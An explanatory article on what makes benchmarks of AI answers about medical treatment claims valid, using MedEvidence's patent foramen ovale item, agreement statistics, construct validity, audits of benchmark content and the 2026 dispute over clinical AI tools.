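# What makes a benchmark for AI-generated biomedical claims valid

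## What a benchmark of biomedical claims contains

A benchmark for biomedical claims is a set of questions, with reference answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The set may be fixed or regularly renewed. The claims here are intervention claims, which state that a treatment, drug, diet or procedure changes an outcome in some group of people. Patients, clinicians and researchers now ask AI systems about such claims, and benchmark scores are the usual evidence for how far to trust the answers. An item is one question with its reference answer and scoring criteria. The answer that counts as correct is the item's label, and the full set of authoritative labels, usually produced by experts, is the gold standard.

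### One item, from question to score

MedEvidence, a benchmark that Polzak, Lozano and colleagues presented in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), contains 284 questions. The sample question is whether stroke prevention is "higher, lower, or the same" with transcatheter device closure of a patent foramen ovale compared to medical therapy. A patent foramen ovale is a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, and some people who have a stroke with no known cause have one. To try to prevent another stroke, cardiologists can close the hole with a device that they pass up through a vein in the groin.

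Researchers split an intervention question into four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Here the intervention is device closure, the comparator is medical therapy (drugs that prevent clots) and the outcome is stroke. The wording omits the population, so a reader has to go to the underlying studies to learn that the question concerns people aged 60 or younger who have a hole in the heart and have already had a stroke.

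The label "no difference" comes from a systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all eligible studies on one question by a stated method. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, publishes such reviews in a standard format, which makes them convenient for building benchmarks. Cochrane's *Patent foramen ovale closure versus medical therapy for preventing further stroke* (2015) includes three randomised trials with 2,303 participants. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups should differ in little else. *Closure or medical therapy for cryptogenic stroke with patent foramen ovale* (2012), the earliest of the three, compared closure with medical therapy alone in patients aged 18 to 60.

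In an observational study, doctors and patients choose the treatment as they normally would, and researchers compare what happened afterwards. A difference in outcomes may therefore come from differences between the patients who received each treatment rather than from the treatment itself. *Meta-analysis of transcatheter closure versus medical therapy for patent foramen ovale* (2012) pooled observational studies and favoured closure, although the first trial had shown no clear benefit. In a practice guideline, a panel, usually from a professional body, reads the evidence and recommends what clinicians should do, weighing benefits against harms, costs and patients' wishes.

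The benchmark tests a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MedEvidence gives the model the trial reports, in full or as abstracts, and requires a rationale followed by one of five labels: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. Other benchmarks test agents that have to search for the studies themselves. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic systems as ones in which the model selects tools, requests information and acts on intermediate findings.

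DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model, answered "uncertain effect" when given the three trials together. It noted that two of them had found no significant difference. The third also found none when its investigators analyzed all patients in their randomly assigned groups, known as intention-to-treat analysis (P = 0.08), but it showed a benefit when they counted only patients who had followed the protocol (P = 0.03). DeepSeek V3 treated this as a conflict. Polzak and colleagues call that overthinking, since systematic reviews normally rely on intention-to-treat analysis. When given the papers one at a time, the same model had answered "no difference" for each.

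A program converts each answer to lower case, strips the spaces and gives a point only if the result exactly matches the label. Near misses and good reasoning earn no credit. "Uncertain effect" does not match "no difference", so DeepSeek V3 scored zero on the item, while 16 of the 24 models got the point. On another item, about cleaning newborns' umbilical cords with chlorhexidine, DeepSeek V3 chose the right label but lost the point because it put asterisks around the word to make it bold. It got 62.4% of items correct overall (95% confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5), the highest score of the 24 models.

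DeepSeek V3 gave a poor reason for answering "uncertain effect", but that answer fits Cochrane's pooled result for stroke at least as well as the label "no difference" does. The risk ratio was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 1.27, so the data were compatible with anything from closure preventing 71% of strokes to closure causing 27% more. The reviewers wrote that they had found no statistically significant difference, and MedEvidence's rules convert that phrase to "no difference", which is a stronger statement.

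More trials have since settled much of the doubt. *Patent foramen ovale closure vs. medical therapy for cryptogenic stroke* (Ahmad, Howard and colleagues, 2018) combined five trials with 3,440 patients and found that closure cut the stroke rate to roughly a third of that under medical therapy (hazard ratio 0.32). *An Updated Meta-Analysis of Patent Foramen Ovale Closure Versus Medical Therapy* (Almuzainy, Hamodat and colleagues, 2025) combined seven trials with 4,539 patients and found a risk ratio of 0.39 (0.21 to 0.72). A model that answered from the current literature would choose "higher" and be marked wrong. The label is defensible only as a record of what the 2015 reviewers concluded from three papers. Polzak and colleagues meant to test for that conclusion, but the question alone doesn't make this clear.

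### Four tasks that look alike

"Does closing a PFO prevent strokes?" can stand for at least four different tests, depending on what the model receives along with it.

A benchmark that gives the model nothing beyond the question tests recall, because the model has to answer from what it learned in training. MedREQAL, a set of 2,786 questions, is an example. Its claims come from Cochrane reviews, but it doesn't test whether a model can weigh evidence, because the model is given no studies to read. Polzak and colleagues class it as fact recall.

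In claim checking, the model also receives the abstract of the 2012 trial and has to decide whether that text supports the claim. In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe to a question about a published abstract. HealthFC includes a medical fact-checking site's finished analysis for each of its 750 claims. A model can do well on this task by reading carefully, without judging whether the trial was any good.

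When several studies differ in size, design or result, the model has to synthesize them by deciding how much weight to give each one. MedEvidence isolates this step by giving the model the right papers, which a search-equipped agent would first have to find. Skill at recall does not seem to carry over to synthesis. Polzak and colleagues compared models tuned on medical text with the general models they were built from, and found that the tuning never improved performance and usually reduced it.

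Advising one patient requires all of this, plus the patient's age and heart anatomy. In the pooled trials of Almuzainy and colleagues, closure clearly reduced strokes in patients who also had an atrial septal aneurysm, a bulge in the wall between the chambers (risk ratio 0.47, interval 0.26 to 0.88). The result for patients without an aneurysm was inconclusive (0.72, 0.47 to 1.11). Closure also raised the risk of new atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, about fivefold. A 45-year-old with an aneurysm and a 70-year-old without one should therefore get different advice. The three trials behind the MedEvidence item provide no direct evidence for the 70-year-old, because they recruited nobody over 60. A good adviser would ask about age and anatomy before answering, but a single-label item cannot reward those questions.

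Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, based on what a system may do: inform, aggregate evidence, recommend, or act under supervision. They argue that a score supports claims only about the level at which the system was tested. On that view, a high recall score does not justify letting a model advise patients.

### How to measure agreement

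Advice comes as free text, so someone has to judge it, typically by marking each criterion on a list as met or not met. Labels also often depend on two people reading the same source. In both cases, the benchmark's builders need to show that a second competent person would have reached the same verdict.

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same verdict. It is simple but easily inflated. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), an expert checked 50 verdicts by an AI judge (a language model used as a grader) and agreed with 49, or 98%. If nearly all the verdicts had been "correct", a rater who marked every case "correct" would have agreed with the judge about as often.

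Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but calculates $p_e$ differently. For two categories, its $p_e$ is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of cases put in one category, averaged across the raters.

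In an example with 100 criteria, two raters each mark 90 as met. They agree on 90 of the 100, with both marking 85 as met and 5 as not met. Of the 10 on which they disagree, each rater marks 5 as met.

- For kappa, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.
- For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88.

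The same verdicts look mediocre on kappa and excellent on AC1. Ye and colleagues list this as a known problem with kappa, which can be low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates. (Had each rater marked half the criteria as met, 90% agreement would give 0.80 on both.) Reporting only AC1 would still be a mistake, because the failures are usually what a safety-minded reader cares about, and of the 10 criteria that one rater marked "not met", the other agreed on only 5. AC1 can also be high when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who tick "met" at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of criteria, for a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. These weaknesses are a reason to report both statistics alongside the raw counts.

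Macro-F1 addresses a related imbalance in comparisons between a model's answers and the gold standard. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of items with that label that the model identified. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 90 items in 100 have the label "higher" and 10 have "uncertain effect", a model that always answers "higher" has 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.47. This matters for intervention claims because Polzak and colleagues found that models were least likely to use the label "uncertain effect".

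### From licensing exams to systematic reviews

The field started with exam questions because they came with answer keys. MedQA took its questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical one, which the testing company Vals AI reproduces, describes a young woman with the signs of cystic fibrosis and asks which complication of a vitamin deficiency she might develop, with four options. PubMedQA, from 2019, used research abstracts instead. Nananukul and Kejriwal set scores on the two side by side:

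| | MedQA (%) | PubMedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (2022) | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (2026) | 94.7 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 87.0 | 78.0 |

Their 14 models did not include the strongest ones. In October 2026 Freyer and colleagues measured 96.86% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the full MedQA test, which leaves 40 wrong answers out of 1,273. MedQA scores had been close to the ceiling for two years by then. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) cites 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) page, which uses its own sample of 2,000 questions, still ranked o1 first in April 2026, at 96.52%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. "Near the top" describes only MedQA, the licensing exam, because the best score on PubMedQA has hardly moved since 2023 and is only a little above the human figure.

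One response to saturation was harder exams. Zuo and colleagues started from 37,543 questions, discarded those that models or people found easy, and kept 4,460, with ten options for each text question. But even a hard exam question has one right option and doesn't let a model answer that the evidence is too weak to say. The options also help models answer. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them, mean accuracy across twelve models and three exam-style benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Researchers have still been slow to change their methods. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with exam questions, and 5% used real patient data.

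Two newer families of benchmark drop the exam format. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores free-text replies in health conversations against rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) written by physicians. The other family, which includes MedEvidence and SciConBench, takes its labels from systematic reviews. SciConBench, from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), has 9,210 questions for agents that must search for the evidence themselves. Its scoring breaks each reply into single facts, then combines the share of those facts that are correct with the share of the review's conclusions that the reply covers. The best of eight models and agents scored 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the test harness blocked leaked answers.

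## What it means for such a benchmark to be valid

The best AI systems get almost full marks on MedQA but only about a third on SciConBench. Someone who wants to know how well AI systems judge treatments has to decide which of these results, if either, measures that ability. Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier with tests of intelligence and depression, and medical researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

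### Construct validity and the evidence for it

A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, so testers infer it from people's answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The term comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the committee's four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. It groups the first two as criterion-oriented, because both compare test scores with a separate measure, the criterion.

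Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, apply this scheme to medical benchmarks. For intervention claims, the construct is the ability to judge whether a treatment changes an outcome, and how sure one can be. Evidence that a benchmark measures it can take several forms:

- Content validity means that the items cover the whole ability. The Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that Alaa and colleagues use as their example, captures six of nine diagnostic criteria for depression, covers two in part and omits agitation. A benchmark made up only of drug questions would have the same kind of gap, since people also ask about diets and operations.
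- Criterion validity means that scores match or predict something outside the test. If a benchmark has it, the models that score highest should also be the ones whose verdicts on new treatments hold up when the trials report.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Models that do well on one set of questions from systematic reviews should do well on another.
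- Discriminant validity means that scores don't follow some unrelated trait. A benchmark lacks it if padding an answer earns points.

Psychologists now tend to treat all of these as evidence for construct validity, and they validate the interpretation of a score rather than the test itself. The same MedQA scores could be a valid measure of exam knowledge but a poor measure of judgment about treatments.

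### Reliability, difficulty and realism

A test can be reliable, meaning it gives the same result when repeated, without being valid. Suppose two graders mark answers about closing a hole in the heart against the 2015 Cochrane review. They could agree every time, for a kappa of 1, but both would mark down a model whose answers reflected later trials, so their grades would not be a valid measure of whether the model knows the current evidence.

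People mistake difficulty for validity because researchers tend to replace a saturated test with a harder one. Most cardiologists would not know the exact number of patients in the first closure trial, but knowing it has little to do with judging whether closure works. Selecting for difficulty can even make a benchmark worse. If builders keep only the questions that strong models miss, they will also keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong.

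An unrealistic test can be valid. Blowing as hard as possible into a spirometer is unlike ordinary breathing, but doctors rely on it because the result tracks airway obstruction. A benchmark built from questions that doctors typed at work would still be invalid if it rewarded answers for merely sounding confident.

Artificial formats are a problem when they prevent the model from doing something the ability requires. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a study in which ChatGPT Health appeared to underestimate 52% of emergencies. The researchers allowed it one multiple-choice answer and no follow-up questions. When OpenAI reran the scenarios without that restriction, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but a group at Macquarie University also concluded that the 52% figure depended heavily on the format.

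### From a high score to a claim about reasoning

People who cite a benchmark score as evidence of good reasoning rely on an argument with five premises, usually unstated:

1. The model scored high. A small sample or a weak comparison can defeat this. DeepSeek V3's score on MedEvidence was uncertain by about six points either way, so a rival a few points lower might be just as good.
2. The items sample the ability. This fails if they cover only part of it, or if a model can answer them some other way. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from exam-style questions, mean accuracy fell by more than 30 points.
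3. The labels are right. An outdated review or a misread conclusion defeats this, as with the label "no difference" for heart closure and stroke.
4. The scorer is accurate. DeepSeek V3 lost a point for putting a correct answer in bold.
5. The answers were not leaked. A model that saw the item in training, or finds the source review online during the test, can repeat the answer without working it out.

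The reader concludes from these five premises that the model reasons well about interventions. All five have to hold. Someone who is certain of the score, gives each of the other four premises a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent should put the chance that all five hold at only 66%.

If a premise is false, the conclusion loses its support, but that doesn't show that the model reasons badly. Wrong labels and overly strict scorers usually lower a good model's score, while leaks raise it. These errors can partly cancel, so a plausible score doesn't rule them out.

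The question closest to construct validity is whether a benchmark's items sample the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers have tried to answer it by comparing benchmarks with hospital records, auditing their contents, and building new benchmarks.

### Exam questions against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues found that 60 of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models over five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. MedQA was the most common, so they tested it against patient records from a large academic hospital.

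They took the correct answer to each MedQA question, classed it as a drug or a diagnosis, and searched for ten physicians' notes with that drug or diagnosis in the "Assessment and Plan" section. This gave them ten real cases for each exam question, all apparently calling on the same piece of knowledge. They then calculated

$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on the real case} \mid \text{correct on the MedQA question})$$

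If a correct exam answer guaranteed a correct decision about a similar patient, α would be 1.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on records | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

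Llama 3 ranked sixth of seven on the exam but first on the records, while GPT-4 ranked second on the exam and sixth on the records. The figures in the table give a correlation of r ≈ −0.06 between the two accuracies, which is practically none, though Alaa and colleagues call it modest. Within a single model, a correct exam answer did give some information about performance on the records. On average, α was about 9 points higher than the model's overall accuracy on records, although for GPT-4 the difference was only one point.

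The experiment is a proof of concept, and seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its low score partly reflects missing answers. Alaa and colleagues also concede that two cases can share an answer without being clinically similar. The criterion is also a problem for intervention claims, because a prescription in a patient's notes records what a doctor decided, which the trials may not support.

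MedQA emphasizes diagnosis over treatment, and its patient descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes because the exam writers included only what a candidate needs. Even without checking hospital records, we can therefore tell that a high MedQA score is weak evidence about treatment decisions.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, studied the content of six public benchmarks, including HealthBench. They removed questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707 of the original 20,034. GPT-5.2 tagged most of these by 16 features, such as the person's age group and what they wanted to know, and a rule-based program tagged the questions about wearable devices. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 and found 97% of the tags reasonable.

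Only 5.5% of the questions were about long-term management of chronic disease, while in a national survey chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Prevention made up 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. Diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity together appeared in fewer than 3% of questions, though many everyday decisions about drugs and diets concern these conditions. Only 4.6% of questions referred to people over 65, and 6.4% to children.

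Doctor visits are an imperfect comparison, because people may ask a chatbot about different things. The age figures also need care, since Rajkomar and colleagues treat the remaining 89% as assuming a generic adult, whether or not the question gives an age. Assuming a generic adult is a separate flaw in an intervention question, where the population is one of the four PICO parts. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that these benchmarks provide almost no evidence on whether models do worse on the missing topics.

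In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at how researchers build benchmarks. Their checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria in five groups: design, data, evaluation method, validity, and documentation and upkeep. A language model proposed scores for 56 medical benchmarks from their papers and documentation, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics then corrected them. The scores were 0 for a criterion not met, 1 for partly met and 2 for fully met.

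Of the 56 benchmarks, 51 did not test whether a model can express uncertainty, 50 did not test whether its answers survive small changes in the input, and 49 did nothing about contamination (a model's exposure to the questions or answers). Thirty-one had no clear audit or expert review of their data, and 45 had no clear maintenance plan. Only 30 included a convincing analysis of whether the content covered the claimed domain. For intervention claims, the missing tests of uncertainty matter most, because half of the question is how sure we are. The lack of maintenance matters almost as much, because new trials change the answers.

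MedCheck measures how carefully a benchmark was built, which is only indirect evidence of validity. The scorers used public documents, so a check that the builders ran but never described would count as missing. Some criteria have little to do with intervention claims. For example, 28 benchmarks failed to align with formal standards such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), but a question about whether a diet lowers blood pressure can be sound without a disease code. A benchmark could also satisfy most of the 46 criteria and still consist of questions that a model can answer from memory.

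### Knowing a guideline and using it

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tried to separate memory from use. Physicians in China wrote the 1,536 items of their Med Evidence Bench at three levels and linked every medical criterion to the passage that supports it. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, and an answer with a safety-critical error earns nothing for that item. Ten systems took the test:

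| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a stated recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standard scenarios | 852 | An explicit clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory records | 365 | A full laboratory report, with the clinical problem left unstated | 0.182–0.447 |

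Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding from the drop that the models know the guidelines but can't apply them, because the levels also differ in response format, scoring criteria and the information supplied. A multiple-choice question has one criterion and includes the right answer among the options. A standard scenario averages between three and four criteria and a laboratory record has about eight, and the model has to write its own answer to both.

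Some of the lost points had little to do with reasoning. On the laboratory records, models averaged 0.165 for matching the case to evidence, which required them to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline. The prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Models averaged 0.366 for applying the right rule to the patient, which did not require a named source. Zhao and colleagues defend requiring a source because it lets a clinician check the advice, but they accept that a correct conclusion could lose points without one. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear whether 0.447 is a poor score.

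Despite these objections, the recall questions no longer distinguish between models, since the best and worst of the ten were seven items apart. A near-maximum recall score also does not guarantee high scores on the other tasks, whatever caused the drop.

There is less evidence on convergent validity. The model rankings on the standard scenarios and the laboratory records had a correlation of 0.19, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.73, so ten models are too few to show whether the two levels measure the same ability. Qwen3.8-Max came third on one and ninth on the other. OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for doctors, came seventh on the scenarios and first on the records.

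Zhao and colleagues also ran a check on discriminant validity, though they don't call it that. They asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, and scores rose by 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Longer answers may contain more correct content, so the increase may not all be bias. Adjusting for length left the ranking on laboratory records unchanged.

A cleaner comparison would test the same recommendation at all three levels and use the same answer format each time. It would also need more treatment questions, because diagnosis accounts for 532 of the 1,536 items and medication assessment for 254.

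### Trying to define the ability

None of this defines a good judgment about an intervention. *Validation Requirements for AI-based Intervention-Evaluation in Aging and Longevity Research and Practice* (Fuellen, Kulaga and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition for one field, treatments meant to extend healthy life. Its example is a 50-year-old man who asks whether to take 5 mg a week of rapamycin, a prescription drug that some people use in the hope of slowing ageing. The paper lists eight requirements for a good answer. The right-hand column below shows what a benchmark could check for each.

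| Requirement | What a benchmark could check |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the verdict matches a reference answer, where good trials exist |
| Usefulness and comprehensiveness | Whether the answer covers a list of expected points; usefulness depends on the person asking |
| Explainability | Whether the reasons are clear, though not whether they produced the answer |
| Causality | Whether the answer separates randomised trials from observational studies |
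| Wider context, including toxicity | Whether it mentions known harms; social and economic factors are harder to list |
| Reproducibility and standard methods | Whether repeated questions get the same answer |
| Data that follow people over time | Whether the answer uses such studies |
| Fit with known mechanisms of ageing | Whether it refers to mechanisms on a consensus list |

Correctness is the requirement that fits a benchmark best, though Fuellen and colleagues call it the hardest to define and check. For most of the other requirements, a scorer can more easily detect that an answer mentions a topic than judge whether it handles the topic well. On the last requirement, Fuellen and colleagues argue that evidence is more likely to be right when it agrees with what biologists already know about ageing. That may be a reasonable starting assumption, but many drugs with plausible mechanisms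 fail in trials, so a scorer that gives points for mechanism would reward a persuasive case for a treatment that doesn't work.

In a first demonstration, Fuellen and colleagues added the requirements to their prompts and had GPT-4 and Claude grade each other's answers. The grades improved, but they acknowledge that having language models judge language models is circular.

Their group then built a benchmark, described in *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* (Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2025). They turned 25 invented patient profiles into 1,000 test cases and collected 56,000 answers. An AI judge with access to experts' comments scored the answers for comprehensiveness, correctness, usefulness, explainability and safety. The group dropped separate scores for causality, standard methods, data over time and mechanisms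 of ageing. Jarchow and colleagues report that they could systematically validate only the judge's correctness verdicts, and only where the experts had supplied a yes-or-no answer.

GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, scored 0.94 for explainability, 0.99 for safety and 0.73 for correctness. An average of the five scores would have hidden that its lowest was for correctness, which matters most to someone deciding whether to take a drug.

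Fuellen and colleagues suggest a much better long-term criterion: whether an AI system's verdicts predict the results of clinical trials that have not yet reported. There is no published answer to leak, and a trial measures a treatment's effect directly, unlike a doctor's prescription. The drawback is having to wait for the trial results.

### The 2026 dispute over clinical AI tools

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study by Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone that compared two medical AI tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. The general-purpose models scored higher on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives figures for two of them. On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

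The third test used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that 12 physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and that three of them rated each answer.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its objections, which Spichak and Kucharski set out, correspond closely to the premises above:

- The general models had already seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions and answers, according to OpenEvidence. Peer reviewers had raised the same concern, so it deserves weight. It applies less well to the 100 physician queries, which the researchers added after peer review and have not released in full.
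- HealthBench, which OpenAI created, rewards arbitrary matters of style. OpenEvidence gave the example of an answer that scored 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. One example shows that the problem exists, without showing how much of a 25-point gap it explains.
- The researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence says they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required and stood by the results.

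UpToDate added that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard, an objection about labels. Kucharski points out that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the United States Medical Licensing Examination a year earlier, and asks whether it would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if it had done badly.

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians judged questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1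 points lower than its loss rate.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company and fixed their analysis in advance. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. The result was weaker but still held among physicians without an OpenEvidence account.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they used different questions, graders and scoring methods. In their study, physicians also compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions side by side, and still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 14.1 points. Vishwanath and colleagues had found OpenEvidence far behind on questions from the same benchmark, using a panel of AI models as graders. The source of the questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The scoring method probably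 matters a good deal, though the studies also used different versions of GPT and Claude.

The physicians' ratings also have validity problems. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to judge a pair of answers on all five dimensions, too short to look up many trials, so "accuracy" here largely means how accurate an answer seemed to a specialist. Every system led on accuracy in the pairs where its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, although the physicians saw the answers with the citations removed. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on the fifth, although Feng and colleagues describe agreement between raters as moderate to high.

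Both studies provide evidence about which answers physicians prefer, but neither checked the answers to real clinical queries against an independent reference standard. It is therefore still unknown which tool is right more often about treatments.

### From test to use

Even a valid score for a tool on its own may not predict how well people do when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues put that conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Kucharski describes a similar gap in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where researchers studied an AI advice tool in almost 1,500 patient encounters. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of encounters. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes, and when they acted on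 its advice, they were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one.

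## How expert reference answers are built

A benchmark can test whether a model is right about treatments only if its labels are right, so its builders have to decide whose answer counts. The four main sources are experts they recruit, practice guidelines, systematic reviews, and results that investigators post in trial registries. The choice of source can change the label even when the evidence is the same. One of the heart-closure trials found no significant benefit in its main analysis but found a significant benefit among patients who had followed the protocol. If a registry entry listed both results, a rule that accepts any P value below 0.05 would label closure as effective. MedEvidence follows the Cochrane reviewers and labels the comparison "no difference". A cardiologist who has read the later trials would probably say that closure works for many patients.

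### Expert opinion

Some questions have no published answer, such as whether a 52-year-old man with a body mass index of 27.5, slightly raised blood sugar and a family history of heart disease should try eating less. Trials of calorie restriction are relevant, but they studied other people. An expert can combine the trial results with the man's circumstances, which is the main reason to use expert opinion as a source of labels.

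Jarchow and colleagues built a longevity benchmark around 25 invented people. The lead author drafted each profile with a reference answer, which consists of a yes or no, a commentary on what a good reply should contain, and keywords that summarise the commentary. Four experts reviewed the drafts in three rounds. They first looked at subsets of the items independently, then revised the full set. Before the third round, when the experts checked everything again, the team split each item into interchangeable parts, with two versions of the person's background, two of the profile, and an optional irrelevant remark (the man in the first profile mentions his blood type). These parts combine into eight versions of each item, and the team ran each version with five different sets of instructions to the model, for a total of 1,000 test cases (25 × 8 × 5).

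Those 1,000 cases share 25 reference answers, so one mistaken answer would affect 40 cases. The variations help show whether a model's advice changes with the wording, but they don't widen the range of medical judgments the benchmark tests.

Expert labels depend on who the experts were and how they weighed the evidence. Jarchow and colleagues try to limit this by defining a correct statement as one that medical evidence supports. For example, the recommended dose of the supplement spermidine is 2 to 10 mg a day, so advice to take 250 mg is wrong. A dose is easy to look up, but deciding whether a particular man should restrict his calories takes judgment. The experts also reviewed drafts, which is a weaker check than answering separately, because someone who reads a proposed answer first may accept it when they would otherwise have written something different. The paper doesn't report how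 often the experts disagreed with the drafts. The lead author was also the human rater who later checked the AI judge's verdicts, so that check could not reveal mistakes in the reference answers.

### Practice guidelines

A guideline records a panel's judgment in print, so benchmark developers can cite the exact sentence behind a label. Zhao and colleagues did this for Med Evidence Bench. Of their 14 clinicians, from seven Chinese hospitals, two set the scope, seven wrote the scoring criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. All of them declared conflicts of interest involving the tested models, related products and guideline organisations. A physician with a direct conflict on a criterion took no part in the final ruling on it.

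A clinician writes a criterion describing one thing an answer should do or avoid, and attaches evidence, which must come from a controlled collection of about 40,000 documents, mainly guidelines, consensus statements and textbooks. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a record of the document's issuer, year and version, the supporting passage, and the patients, tests, thresholds and region the passage applies to. An AI system then searches the collection and labels the criterion as verified, insufficiently supported or mismatched to the case. Physicians review each finding, then revise and resubmit the criterion until it can be fully traced to a supporting passage, and they alone decide what to include.

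The check for mismatches is especially useful for intervention claims. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for adults with healthy kidneys, and a criterion cites it for a patient with kidney failure. The criterion is wrong even though the citation is genuine. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't accept a citation as proof that a recommendation fits the case. They also matched the wording of each criterion to the strength of the evidence, for example by distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of".

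A recommendation differs from a finding about whether a treatment works because panels also consider costs, preferences and local services. Two panels can therefore read the same trials and recommend different things, and a benchmark built on one country's guidelines may penalise a model for following another's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is mostly Chinese, so an answer that relied on equivalent international guidance may have lost points. Even when a citation is precise, experts can disagree about how to use the passage. When three physicians graded whether a model had applied evidence correctly to a patient, their individual kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69.

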